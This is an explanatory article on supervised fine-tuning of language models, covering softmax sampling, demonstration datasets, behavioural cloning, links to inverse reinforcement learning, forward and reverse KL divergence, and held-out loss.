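# Supervised fine-tuning as imitation of demonstrations: the likelihood objective, its split into tokens, and what it teaches

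## Language models, demonstrations and fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage of language model training in which developers take a model already trained on a very large amount of general text and train it further on pairs of prompts and responses. This makes responses like those in the examples more probable when the model receives similar prompts. It turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions, follows instructions and calls software tools. SFT is a form of imitation learning because the training signal comes entirely from responses that the developers chose as worth copying, and nobody scores the model's own answers.

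### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and other short strings from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection, has about 152,000 tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The model predicts each token from the context, which is the prompt plus any of the response it has already produced. Every model has a maximum context length, which for Beam is a million tokens.

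For a given context the network computes one number for each token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. Logits can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and after the context "The capital of France is" their logits are 3 for "Paris", 1 for "Lyon" and 0 for "a". The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, and their sum is 23.80. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same amount to all three would not change the probabilities.

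To write text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the context, and runs the network again. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end of the response. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is: the software divides every logit by the temperature before it applies the softmax. For the same three logits this gives:

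| Token | Logit | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3 | 0.980 | 0.844 | 0.629 |
| Lyon | 1 | 0.018 | 0.114 | 0.231 |
| a | 0 | 0.002 | 0.042 | 0.140 |

Low temperatures concentrate the probability on the most likely token, and high ones spread it out. Developers often also exclude the least likely tokens. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues tested their Olmo 3 models, whose data and code are public, at temperature 0.6 and kept only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95 (*Olmo 3*, 2025). At that temperature "Paris" has a probability of 0.959 in the example, so it would be the only token kept.

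A model draws its answer to a prompt at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Each possible answer has a probability, and training of any kind changes those probabilities.

### Pretraining

The logits depend on the network's parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. Pretraining gives them useful values. At each position in ordinary text, the network predicts the next token from the ones before it, and the parameters are adjusted slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Because no one has to label the text, pretraining can use enormous amounts of it. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained Olmo 3 on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, including crawled web text and academic PDFs. They then trained it on 100 billion tokens of selected material that emphasized mathematics, code and question answering (a phase called midtraining), and finally on another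 50 or 100 billion to extend the context length. Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text the way similar text tends to continue. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because the web pages it was trained on contain quizzes as well as explanations.

That picture of the base model is slightly too simple for current practice. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the midtraining mix to prepare the model for later stages. Such a base model has already been trained on many texts that resemble SFT examples, and some of the finished assistant's abilities may come from that earlier training.

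### Demonstrations and who writes them

The examples used in SFT are called demonstrations. A short one might pair the prompt "Why does bread go stale?" with the response "Mostly because the starch in it slowly recrystallises, which makes the crumb firm. Warming the bread reverses some of this." In the training file, marker tokens show where the user's part ends and the assistant's begins. Training is again next-token prediction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook on building such systems, describes the loss as the same as in pretraining, except that only the response tokens count towards it.

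Many demonstrations are now much longer than two sentences. Those for "thinking" models include reasoning before the answer, and the Olmo team allowed up to 32,000 tokens for it. Demonstrations for agents, which are models that act through tools, record sequences of tool calls and what each call returned.

People still write some demonstrations, but handwritten ones have become a small share of the data in openly documented models. Reflection used both handwritten and synthetic examples to teach Beam how to reply when a user asks which model it is. Together they make up 0.48% of the examples and 0.01% of the tokens in the SFT mixture for one of the two expert models that Reflection later merged into Beam.

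More often the demonstrator is a stronger model. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on solutions written by a 30-billion-parameter model. They used rejection sampling, in which the larger model attempts each problem, a program checks the attempts, and only the solutions that pass go into the training set. The program could check the physics answers because the team had asked for each one as a short Python function, whose output it could compare with a reference.

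A third source of demonstrations is an earlier version of the model being developed. For the agentic half of Beam, Reflection sampled responses from such a version and kept those that passed filters for correctness and quality. The company also preferred older checkpoints (saved versions of the same model) for responses that should depend on the model's own knowledge. For example, a demonstration of admitting ignorance has to match the gaps in this model's knowledge, which differ from those of other models.

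Filtering a model's responses for correctness gives the student a better demonstrator than the model itself. If the model solves a problem in three of sixteen attempts, only those three enter the training set. The gain depends on how responses are checked. A filter that checks only the final answer also keeps responses that reached it by faulty steps.

*Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on another recent model, describes a mixed procedure. The developers first trained a preliminary model, used it to find the decisions where failed attempts tended to go wrong, and generated corrected actions for similar situations. They added these to a corpus drawn mainly from Nemotron, a published family of datasets. They then trained the final model afresh from the pretrained checkpoint, using the preliminary model only to produce data.

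### A present-day dataset

Olmo 3 shows what a complete SFT dataset looks like. The version for the 7-billion-parameter Think model, which reasons at length before it answers, has 2,268,468 demonstrations. Grouped by the categories that Ettinger and colleagues use, with shares calculated from their counts, it breaks down as follows:

| Category | Demonstrations | Share | Main source of the responses |
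|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 956,835 | 42.2% | QwQ-32B |
| Coding | 669,354 | 29.5% | QwQ-32B |
| Chat and precise instructions | 448,769 | 19.8% | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 |
| Multilingual | 98,597 | 4.3% | DeepSeek R1 |
| Safety | 89,642 | 4.0% | DeepSeek R1 |
| Other | 5,271 | 0.2% | DeepSeek R1 |

QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 are reasoning models from the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, respectively. The team kept QwQ's programs in its largest coding set only if they passed automatically generated tests. It kept QwQ's responses to precise instructions only if a program confirmed that they met the stated constraints. Chat responses have no reference answers to check against, so the team relied on general filters that removed incomplete reasoning, heavy repetition and mentions of other companies' models.

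The total number of examples overstates the variety of the prompts. The largest mathematics set has nearly 753,000 entries, but most of its prompts appear 16 times with different solutions, which suggests roughly 47,000 distinct problems. This repetition shows the model several ways to reach the same answer.

SFT datasets have also grown. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, counts about 939,000 prompts in the SFT mixture of OLMo 2, the generation before Olmo 3. Olmo 3 Instruct, the variant that answers directly, had an SFT stage of 2.1 million examples, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reused the recipe.

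The make-up of the mixture matters at least as much as its size. In trial runs, Ettinger and colleagues started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 from one category at a time. Adding demonstrations of precise instruction following raised the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable constraints, from 35.7 to 70.4, but lowered the score on a coding test from 35.4 to 25.0. Most categories improved performance on some test, so the team included some of each.

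A mixture can look very different when measured in tokens instead of examples. Safety demonstrations make up 1.62% of the examples in the Beam mixture but only 0.18% of its tokens, because refusals and short replies contain so few tokens. Multi-turn conversations make up 15.10% of the examples and 24.53% of the tokens.

### The order of training

SFT comes after pretraining and before reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model produces its own responses, each response receives a numerical score called a reward, and training adjusts the parameters so that responses with higher rewards become more probable. For example, a program might check the answer to a mathematics problem and assign a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.

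Some developers add a step between the two. Olmo 3, for example, went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Together, these later stages are called post-training, and they are much shorter than pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, pretraining in the broad sense took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and post-training took about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings.

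One practical reason to train on demonstrations before RL is that RL can only strengthen behaviour the model already produces occasionally. If sixteen attempts at a problem all earn 0, the usual algorithms learn nothing from them because no attempt scored better than another. Reflection had this problem when it wanted Beam to decline questions that it could not answer. The model hardly ever declined, so RL had almost nothing to reinforce, and the team first used demonstrations to teach it to decline. This order is conventional but not necessary, since Ettinger and colleagues also trained a variant of Olmo 3 by RL directly from the base model.

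Developers differ in how much they rely on SFT. For Beam, it was a short phase that set response formats and tool-call syntax and introduced some reasoning behaviour, before four weeks of RL with over 100 million sampled attempts. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, similarly writes that SFT "teaches form". *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which describes an Nvidia model, credits SFT with many more skills, including reasoning, conversation, instruction following and software engineering.

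Scores from Olmo 3 suggest that how much SFT contributes depends on what the demonstrations contain. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter Think model reached 66.2% after SFT and 78.1% at the end of all training, so imitation produced most of its final score before any training on rewards. The Instruct model of the same size, which answers without a separate reasoning trace, scored 8.2% after SFT and 57.9% at the end. Part of the gap between the two models reflects how much working each writes out.

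When Ettinger and colleagues trained the finished Olmo SFT model further on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B, another strong open model, its performance got worse. The same responses helped when they paired each with a poorer one from a much smaller model and trained on the contrast through DPO. They concluded that their model was close to the limit of what it could learn from imitation alone.

### Origins

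Learning by copying a demonstrator is much older than language models. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) presented a small neural network that took images from a camera and a laser range finder and output the direction a vehicle should travel to stay on the road. Pomerleau trained it on simulated road images and tested it on Carnegie Mellon University's experimental vehicle. In his 1990 follow-up, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, the network instead learned from a person's driving in under five minutes and steered a converted Chevrolet van at up to 20 miles per hour. During the 1990s, researchers who reconstructed human operators' skills from recordings of their actions named the approach behavioural cloning. In language modelling, SFT became the usual first step after pretraining in 2022, when OpenAI built InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on responses written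 by hired contractors and then applying reinforcement learning.

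## Fine-tuning as behavioural cloning

The network that steered Pomerleau's van and a fine-tuned language model both learn by behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. Training adjusts the network until it predicts a demonstrator's choices from the situations the demonstrator faced.

### States, actions and an unobserved reward

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, a model of decisions taken in sequence, where each decision affects the next situation. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, use a version with these parts:

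- A state $s$ describes the current situation. For the van, this is roughly what the camera and range finder show.
- An action $a$ is a choice made in that state, such as a steering direction.
- A transition rule gives the probability of each next state once the action is taken. Physics and traffic supply it for the van.
- The horizon $H$ is the number of steps.

A policy $\pi$ gives a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action in each state. Running a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, the sequence $(s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H)$. The learner receives $n$ trajectories from the demonstrator, whom this literature calls the expert. A reward function measures how well each step went, but the learner never observes it.

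Behavioural cloning searches the set $\Pi$ of policies that the network can represent and picks the one that gives the demonstrator's actions the highest total log probability:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi(a_h^i \mid s_h^i)$$

No reward appears in the formula, but copying is still sensible when the reward is unknown, by an argument that Rohatgi and colleagues take from earlier work by Foster and colleagues. Suppose the total reward of a trajectory always lies between 0 and 1, and each state records everything that came before it. Then the clone's largest possible shortfall in average reward, over all such reward functions, equals the total variation distance between the clone's and the demonstrator's distributions over trajectories. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to any set of trajectories.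 If it is 0.03, the clone's average reward is at most 0.03 below the demonstrator's for any such reward function, though a faithful clone of a poor demonstrator will also perform poorly.

### One response, step by step

For text, the state is the prompt plus the response so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token. Suppose the prompt is "Is 91 prime?" and the demonstrated response is "No, 7 × 13", which splits into five tokens and an end marker.

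| Step | State | Demonstrated action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is 91 prime? | No |
| 2 | Is 91 prime? No | , |
| 3 | Is 91 prime? No, | 7 |
| 4 | Is 91 prime? No, 7 | × |
| 5 | Is 91 prime? No, 7 × | 13 |
| 6 | Is 91 prime? No, 7 × 13 | end of response |

The trajectory stops at the end marker. If the model never produces one, it stops at a maximum length, as specified in *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models. Behavioural cloning treats the six rows as six classification problems, each with one correct answer from the whole vocabulary. With these states and actions, the formula above becomes next-token prediction on the response, which is SFT, so this part of the match with robotics is exact.

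### Where text differs from driving

Nobody can write down the van's transition rule in full, but the rule for text is simple: the next state is the old state with one more token, with probability 1. Developers can therefore let a model practise using only computing time, without risking a crash. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) concludes that a developer with a file of demonstrations already has the dynamics but lacks the reward.

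The state also includes every earlier decision, as in row 5 of the table, whereas a single camera frame does not show how the van reached its position. Having the full history satisfies the condition behind the guarantee on lost reward, at least while the text fits in the model's context.

The same property makes mistakes permanent. A van that drifts towards the verge can steer back to the middle of the lane, where the demonstrations cover what to do, but a model that has written "Yes" to the question about 91 cannot return to row 1. It can continue with "Yes, wait, no", but that is a new state, and the demonstrations may contain nothing like it. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a reason why practice on a model's own output may help less in text than in control problems. They also mention a system by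 Cundy and Ermon that gets around the problem with an extra "backward" token, which lets the model change a token it has already chosen.

### When the outside world answers

Unlike in the cases so far, a model that uses tools writes text that also triggers events outside the response. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, train small models to operate a web browser, starting with behavioural cloning on a larger model's successful episodes. At each step the agent receives a text outline of the current page and writes a response in five parts: its reasoning, a plan, the number of the current plan step, notes to itself, and one command such as a click. The browser executes only the command and returns a new page.

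The token-level process works as before within each response, but not between responses. The browser behaves almost deterministically, but the agent cannot work out the next page by appending its click to the text. It also sees only a rendering of the website, not its full state. One page outline can run to thousands of tokens, so the software keeps only the newest page and the agent's earlier responses in context. The agent therefore loses anything it didn't write down about an earlier page, and any false note it wrote stays in context for the rest of the task.

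In a recorded browsing episode, the demonstrator chose the reasoning and the clicks, and the browser produced the pages. The pages are part of the state, not actions to copy, so developers normally leave them out of the loss. A conversation has the same structure, with the user's messages in place of the pages.

### The whole response as one action

Researchers often use a coarser description, called a contextual bandit, in which the state is the prompt, the action is the entire response, and the episode ends after one step. *CPGD* (2025), which proposes a reinforcement learning method, describes both versions. The one-step version suits training in which a person or program scores only finished answers, and it loses little information about the dynamics because they are deterministic.

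For SFT, the two descriptions give the same objective because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about $6.6 \times 10^{51}$ possible ten-token responses, too many for a network to list or a dataset to cover. The token version replaces one choice among all these responses with ten choices among 152,000 tokens. It also includes the intermediate states needed to study what a model does after its own first mistake.

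### Other ways to learn from a demonstrator

Behavioural cloning needs only a fixed set of demonstrations. Interactive imitation, of which DAgger is the best-known algorithm, runs the learner and asks the demonstrator what to do in the states the learner reaches. This is much easier when the demonstrator is a model that can be queried through an interface than when it is a contractor who wrote an answer last year.

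Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the missing reward by finding a reward function under which the demonstrations are good behaviour, and trains a policy to do well under it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes one formulation that keeps the SFT objective but requires the policy to be optimal under some reward model. In practice, training alternates between adjusting the reward model to score demonstrations above the policy's own responses and adjusting the policy to score higher.

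Distillation on full probabilities uses more information per token than training on written demonstrations. When a teacher completes "The capital of France is", a demonstration contains only the token the teacher sampled. Distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for all the possible tokens, including "Paris", "Lyon" and "a". This requires access to those probabilities. Ishmam and Marino note that the strongest closed models do not expose them, so a student can learn only from those models' text. The word "distillation" often also covers SFT on a teacher's text, which is behavioural cloning.

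### Demonstrators of unequal skill

In the theory, one expert provides the demonstrations, but real datasets have many writers, some of them careless. Sun even introduces behavioural cloning by assuming that every demonstrated action is optimal. If the framing required this, it would fit almost no SFT dataset.

It does not need it. A mixture of writers is itself a policy:

$$\pi_E(a \mid s) = \sum_k P(k \mid s)\, \pi_k(a \mid s)$$

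Here $\pi_k$ is the policy of writer $k$, and $P(k \mid s)$ is the probability that writer $k$ produced the text so far. Suppose a careful writer answers "No" to "Is 91 prime?" 90% of the time, a careless one 50% of the time, and each supplies half the data. A perfect clone answers "No" 70% of the time, so it is less accurate than the careful writer but more accurate than the careless one.

Because the state includes earlier text, the clone can also use that text as evidence of who is writing. Suppose the careful writer begins with a line of working in 80% of responses and the careless one in 20%, and that each writer's accuracy is the same with or without it. After a line of working, the probability that the careful writer is the author is 0.8, and the probability of "No" rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. In the Olmo 3 data, the prompt alone is often strong evidence of the writer, since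 QwQ-32B wrote the mathematics responses and DeepSeek R1 wrote the refusals.

Sampling temperature can also change the result. If "Yes" and "No" are the only options, a temperature of 0.5 raises the 70% to about 84%. This makes the model more accurate if most of the demonstrators are right, and less accurate if most are wrong.

The definition still holds despite this objection, but "expert" no longer implies skill. The guarantee on lost reward is relative to the mixture, which may be mediocre. The problem is worse for inverse reinforcement learning, because the alternating procedure above treats demonstrations as better than the model's own responses. When the model already outperforms the careless writer, that procedure can penalise the better answer.

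### Supervised fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

Some papers raise a different challenge by reformulating SFT as inverse reinforcement learning. If the reformulation is correct, the distinction between copying actions and inferring a reward seems less clear.

In notes labelled preliminary, Sun argues that SFT already matches the model's distribution over whole responses to the demonstrator's, with forward KL divergence as the measure of mismatch. Several inverse reinforcement learning methods match distributions under other measures, and Sun derives versions of them for language models. These versions need both fresh samples from the model and a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell demonstrations from samples.

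Wulfmeier and colleagues make the connection usable without fresh samples. Up to scaling, their loss, averaged over the demonstrated tokens, is

$$-\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda \left(\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, v(s')\right)^2$$

The first term is the SFT loss. In the second, $v(s)$ is a value for the current state, computed from the model's logits, $s'$ is the state after the token, and $\gamma$ discounts later steps. The expression in brackets acts as an implicit reward for the token, and squaring it penalises large rewards. Setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves only the SFT loss, while any value above zero makes the loss on a token also depend on the state it leads to.

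On T5 and PaLM 2 models, which are small by current standards, the extra term somewhat improved scores on mathematics and summarisation and more clearly increased the variety of responses. It also lengthened an update of the largest T5 model from 1,031 to 1,355 milliseconds. Training the model on its own samples too added variety but hardly improved task performance.

The same team then checked whether the implicit rewards correlated with response quality. For summaries, the rank correlation between a response's total reward and its word overlap with a reference summary was 0.64 for the inverse method and −0.05 for plain SFT. For mathematics problems, the rank correlation between total reward and correctness was 0.17 for the inverse method and −0.02 for plain SFT. The inverse method also used some of the model's own samples in this test, so the extra term may not explain the whole difference.

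Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, go further and argue that plain SFT learns a reward for every token. They read each logit as the token's immediate reward $r$ plus the value $V$ of the state that follows. With no discounting, the softmax then gives

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = r(s, a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

When the terms are summed along a response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt. Maximising likelihood is the same as maximising the objective of an existing method, IQ-Learn, provided that nothing penalises the size of the rewards.

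The algebra is correct, but it shows less than it seems to, because many different rewards lead to the same best policy and $r = \log \pi$ is just one of them. In the example with the capital of France, this reward is −0.17 for "Paris", −2.17 for "Lyon" and −3.17 for "a". Maximising it together with the usual bonus for randomness gives exactly the probabilities the SFT model already had, so any improvement has to come from using the reward in some other way.

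Li and colleagues do use it in another way, scoring each token by its log probability under the finished SFT model minus its log probability under a checkpoint from halfway through SFT. This rewards tokens that the second half of training made more likely. They then apply reinforcement learning to the model's own responses, using the same 100,000 prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the resulting model to the SFT model on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. A score of 50% means no difference.

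| Model | Score relative to halfway checkpoint | Log probability alone |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62.5% | 46.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.2% | 44.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.9% | 48.1% |

When log probability alone was used to score responses, every model ended up worse than plain SFT. One cause is that log probabilities are never positive, so short responses tend to get higher scores. The useful signal came from comparing two checkpoints and training on newly sampled responses, neither of which is part of SFT.

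Later work has mostly learned the reward separately. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, fit a reward over a small set of readable features of a response, using a light discriminator to tell demonstrations from the model's samples. The method improved both base models and models that had already been through SFT. *rePIRL* (2026) learns scores for intermediate reasoning steps from expert trajectories. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) drops the demonstrated reasoning and keeps only reference answers. A judge model estimates the probability that an answer is a reference, and that probability is the only reward. All of these methods learn more from demonstrations than SFT does by having the model generate its own responses during training, which behavioural cloning never does.

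## The maximum-likelihood objective

The effect of maximising the log probability of demonstrations is easiest to see when each response counts as a single outcome.

### The loss on a whole response

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ the demonstrated response, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model would write exactly that response. The loss on the pair is $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, as *RLSR* (2025), a paper that compares SFT with a reinforcement learning alternative, states it. Statisticians call this quantity the log loss or negative log-likelihood, and call its average over data the cross-entropy. For $n$ demonstrations the average is

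$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is in nats. A response with probability 0.2 has a loss of 1.61 nats, one with probability 0.02 has a loss of 3.91, and each further tenfold drop in probability adds 2.30.

The probability that the model would write all $n$ responses, given the prompts, is the product of the $n$ separate probabilities. The loss uses logarithms because they turn this product into a sum. The parameters with the lowest average loss therefore make the whole dataset most probable, which is why the method is called maximum likelihood.

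Long responses have tiny probabilities. If a response has 1,000 tokens and the loss is half a nat per token, the total loss is 500 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about $10^{-217}$. The absolute number means little, so developers watch how the loss changes during training and how it compares between models.

### Why maximum likelihood means matching the demonstrator

Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the demonstrator gives response $y$. With unlimited demonstrations for a prompt, the average loss on it settles at

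$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_y p \log p$ splits this into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}}_{\text{forward KL divergence}} \;+\; \underbrace{\left(-\sum_y p(y \mid x) \log p(y \mid x)\right)}_{\text{demonstrator's entropy}}$$

The entropy measures how varied the demonstrator's responses are. It does not depend on $\pi$, so training cannot change it, and lowering the loss is the same as lowering the forward KL divergence.

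That divergence is never negative. Since $\log t \le t - 1$ for every positive $t$,

$$-\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y p \log \frac{\pi}{p} \;\le\; \sum_y p\left(\frac{\pi}{p} - 1\right) \;\le\; 1 - 1 = 0$$

Both sides are equal only when $\pi = p$ for every response. The model that maximizes the objective therefore copies the demonstrator's distribution exactly, including how often each answer appears.

Suppose 60% of demonstrators answer a question with A and 40% with B. The table shows what happens as the model's probability of A varies.

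| Model's probability of A | Average loss (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.020 |
| 60% | 0.673 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.984 | 0.311 |
| 99% | 1.848 | 1.175 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

The best model answers A 60% of the time and still has a loss of 0.673 nats, which is the demonstrators' entropy. A model certain of A has infinite loss, because some demonstrators answer B and $-\log 0$ is infinite. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so in practice the loss is large but finite. If the logit for A is 10 higher than the logit for B, each demonstration of B has a loss of about 10 nats.

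Real datasets hold only a sample of what the demonstrator might have written. Most prompts in the largest Olmo 3 mathematics set come with 16 different solutions, so the average training loss on such a prompt cannot fall below $\log 16 \approx 2.77$ nats per response. For a prompt with a single response the minimum is zero, and a large network can approach it by memorising. The model learns something like the 60/40 split only because it uses the same parameters for many similar prompts. Developers therefore keep some demonstrations out of training and measure the loss on those. This held-out loss estimates the entropy plus the KL divergence, and it rises when memorisation makes the model overconfident.

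### Covering everything the demonstrators say

Forward KL averages over the demonstrator's responses, so it includes a large term for any response that the demonstrator often gives and the model almost never gives. Responses that the demonstrator would never give add no term, even if the model gives them. They increase the divergence only by taking up probability that could have gone to demonstrated responses.

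This matters when the model cannot copy the demonstrator exactly. Suppose demonstrators name "New York" and "Los Angeles" equally often, and a restricted model has to choose the two words independently. It writes "New" with probability $a$ (otherwise "Los") and "York" with probability $b$ (otherwise "Angeles"), so its average loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(ab) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\big((1-a)(1-b)\big)$$

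The loss is lowest at $a = b = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The best-fitting model produces all four combinations equally often, so half of its answers are "New Angeles" or "Los York". Raising both probabilities to 0.9 would reduce the non-existent cities to 18% of answers, but the loss would rise from 1.386 to 2.408 nats, because "Los Angeles" would have a probability of only 1%.

Reverse KL divergence swaps the roles of the two distributions and averages over the model's own responses:

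$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

Now any probability on "New Angeles" is ruinous, since $p$ is zero there, while leaving out "Los Angeles" has a modest price.

| Model | Non-existent cities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent words, each at 50% | 50% | 0.693 | infinite |
| Always "New York" | 0% | infinite | 0.693 |
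| Second word depends on the first | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Under reverse KL, the restricted model would produce one real city and never the other. The literature describes forward KL as mass-covering and reverse KL as mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

An ordinary language model belongs in the last row, because it conditions the next word on "New". But it can be restricted in other ways. Suppose a demonstration gives the product of two six-digit numbers with no working, and the student cannot multiply them in one step. Its loss is lowest when it spreads probability over many numbers of about the right size, so nearly every number it writes will be wrong. If the demonstrator sometimes writes out the working, a student trained on reverse KL could learn to always write it out.

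Sun concludes from the mass-covering property that SFT suits closed-ended tasks best. When only one answer is acceptable and the demonstrators give it, their distribution has a single peak, so the two divergences favour the same behaviour. For open-ended tasks the choice is less clear than his conclusion suggests, because a mode-seeking model produces cleaner output but drops answers that are just as good.

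Reverse KL is also harder to minimise, because the formula needs the demonstrator's probability for each of the model's responses, which a file of demonstrations does not contain. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) trains a discriminator, as Sun does, to estimate the ratio of the demonstrator's probability $p$ to the model's probability $\pi$. Given equal numbers of demonstrations and model responses, the ideal discriminator assigns a response the probability $D = p/(p + \pi)$ of being a demonstration, so $\log D - \log(1 - D)$ equals $\log(p/\pi)$, the log of the missing ratio. For a response with $p = 0.3$ and $\pi = 0.1$, $D$ is 0.75 and the log ratio is $\log 3$, or 1.10.

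### Likelihood and quality

The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the demonstrated response. If the demonstration is "Take 5 mg once a day," one model might give this response half the time and otherwise write "Take 5 mg daily." A second model might also give it half the time, but otherwise write "Take 50 mg once a day." Both have a loss of 0.693 nats. A third model that gives the demonstrated response 40% of the time and harmless paraphrases the rest of the time has a loss of 0.916 nats, which is higher than the second model's even though the third model never gives the wrong dose.

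More demonstrations would help somewhat. If demonstrators use both harmless wordings and never write the overdose, a model that learns to do the same has a lower loss than one that writes the overdose. But the size of the reduction depends only on the probabilities, so correcting a dangerous habit can lower the loss by the same amount as correcting an overuse of unusual adverbs.

When the KL divergence between the demonstrators and the clone is small enough, the clone's quality must be close to theirs. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance, which limits how much average reward the clone can lose, by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. For the model that answers A and B equally often when the demonstrators split 60/40, the KL divergence is 0.020 and the bound is 0.10, which is also the true distance. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves guarantees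 for clones trained on a finite number of demonstrations.

This inequality soon stops being useful as responses get longer. A gap of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, which gives an upper bound of 2.24 on a distance that can never exceed 1. Models with similarly low loss can then differ widely in quality, depending on which mistakes make up the gap.

### Held-out loss as a guide to performance

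*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports SFT on about 13,000 prompts for 16 epochs, or passes through the training data. The held-out loss started to get worse after the first epoch. With further epochs, though, human raters liked the responses better, and a reward model, a network trained to predict such ratings, scored them higher. OpenAI therefore selected its final SFT model by reward-model score instead of held-out loss.

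Held-out loss can rise even as sampled answers match the demonstrations more often, because the loss penalises overconfidence heavily. Suppose a model chooses between two answers to each held-out question. Early in training, it gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7, and that answer matches the demonstration 70% of the time. Later, it gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.99, and that answer matches 80% of the time. The average loss rises from 0.611 to 0.929 nats because each miss now has a loss of 4.6 nats, but the share of sampled answers that match the demonstration also rises, from 58% to 79%.

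The same divergence appears in current reasoning models. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained the Olmo 3 7B base model on samples from its own SFT dataset. They held the number of updates at 51,200 and varied how often the examples repeated. After one pass over 51,200 examples, the model averaged 17% accuracy on two years of AIME and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. After 32 passes over 1,600 examples, it averaged 39%. As the number of passes increased, the training loss fell towards zero while the loss on 1,000 held-out examples rose substantially.

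Much of that improvement came from learning to stop. After a single pass, only 24% of responses ended within the limit of 30,000 tokens, compared with about 89% after 32 passes, and a response that doesn't end gives no answer. Repetition helps only up to a point. The smaller Qwen3-4B reached 29.1% at eight passes but fell to 12.4% at 128. The rising held-out loss therefore failed to show where the best model was, and such a rise does not prove that a model is getting better.

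Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found held-out loss more useful, but they used it to predict a different outcome, which SFT model would be best after a later round of RL. In their set-up, each RL run could take five days. They trained many versions of two models on mathematics, varying the number of examples and epochs, and then ran RL on them. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance after RL, where 1 means the predicted ranking matched the actual one exactly.

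| Predictor, measured after SFT | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single attempt | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| At least one success in 64 attempts | 0.95 | 0.92 |

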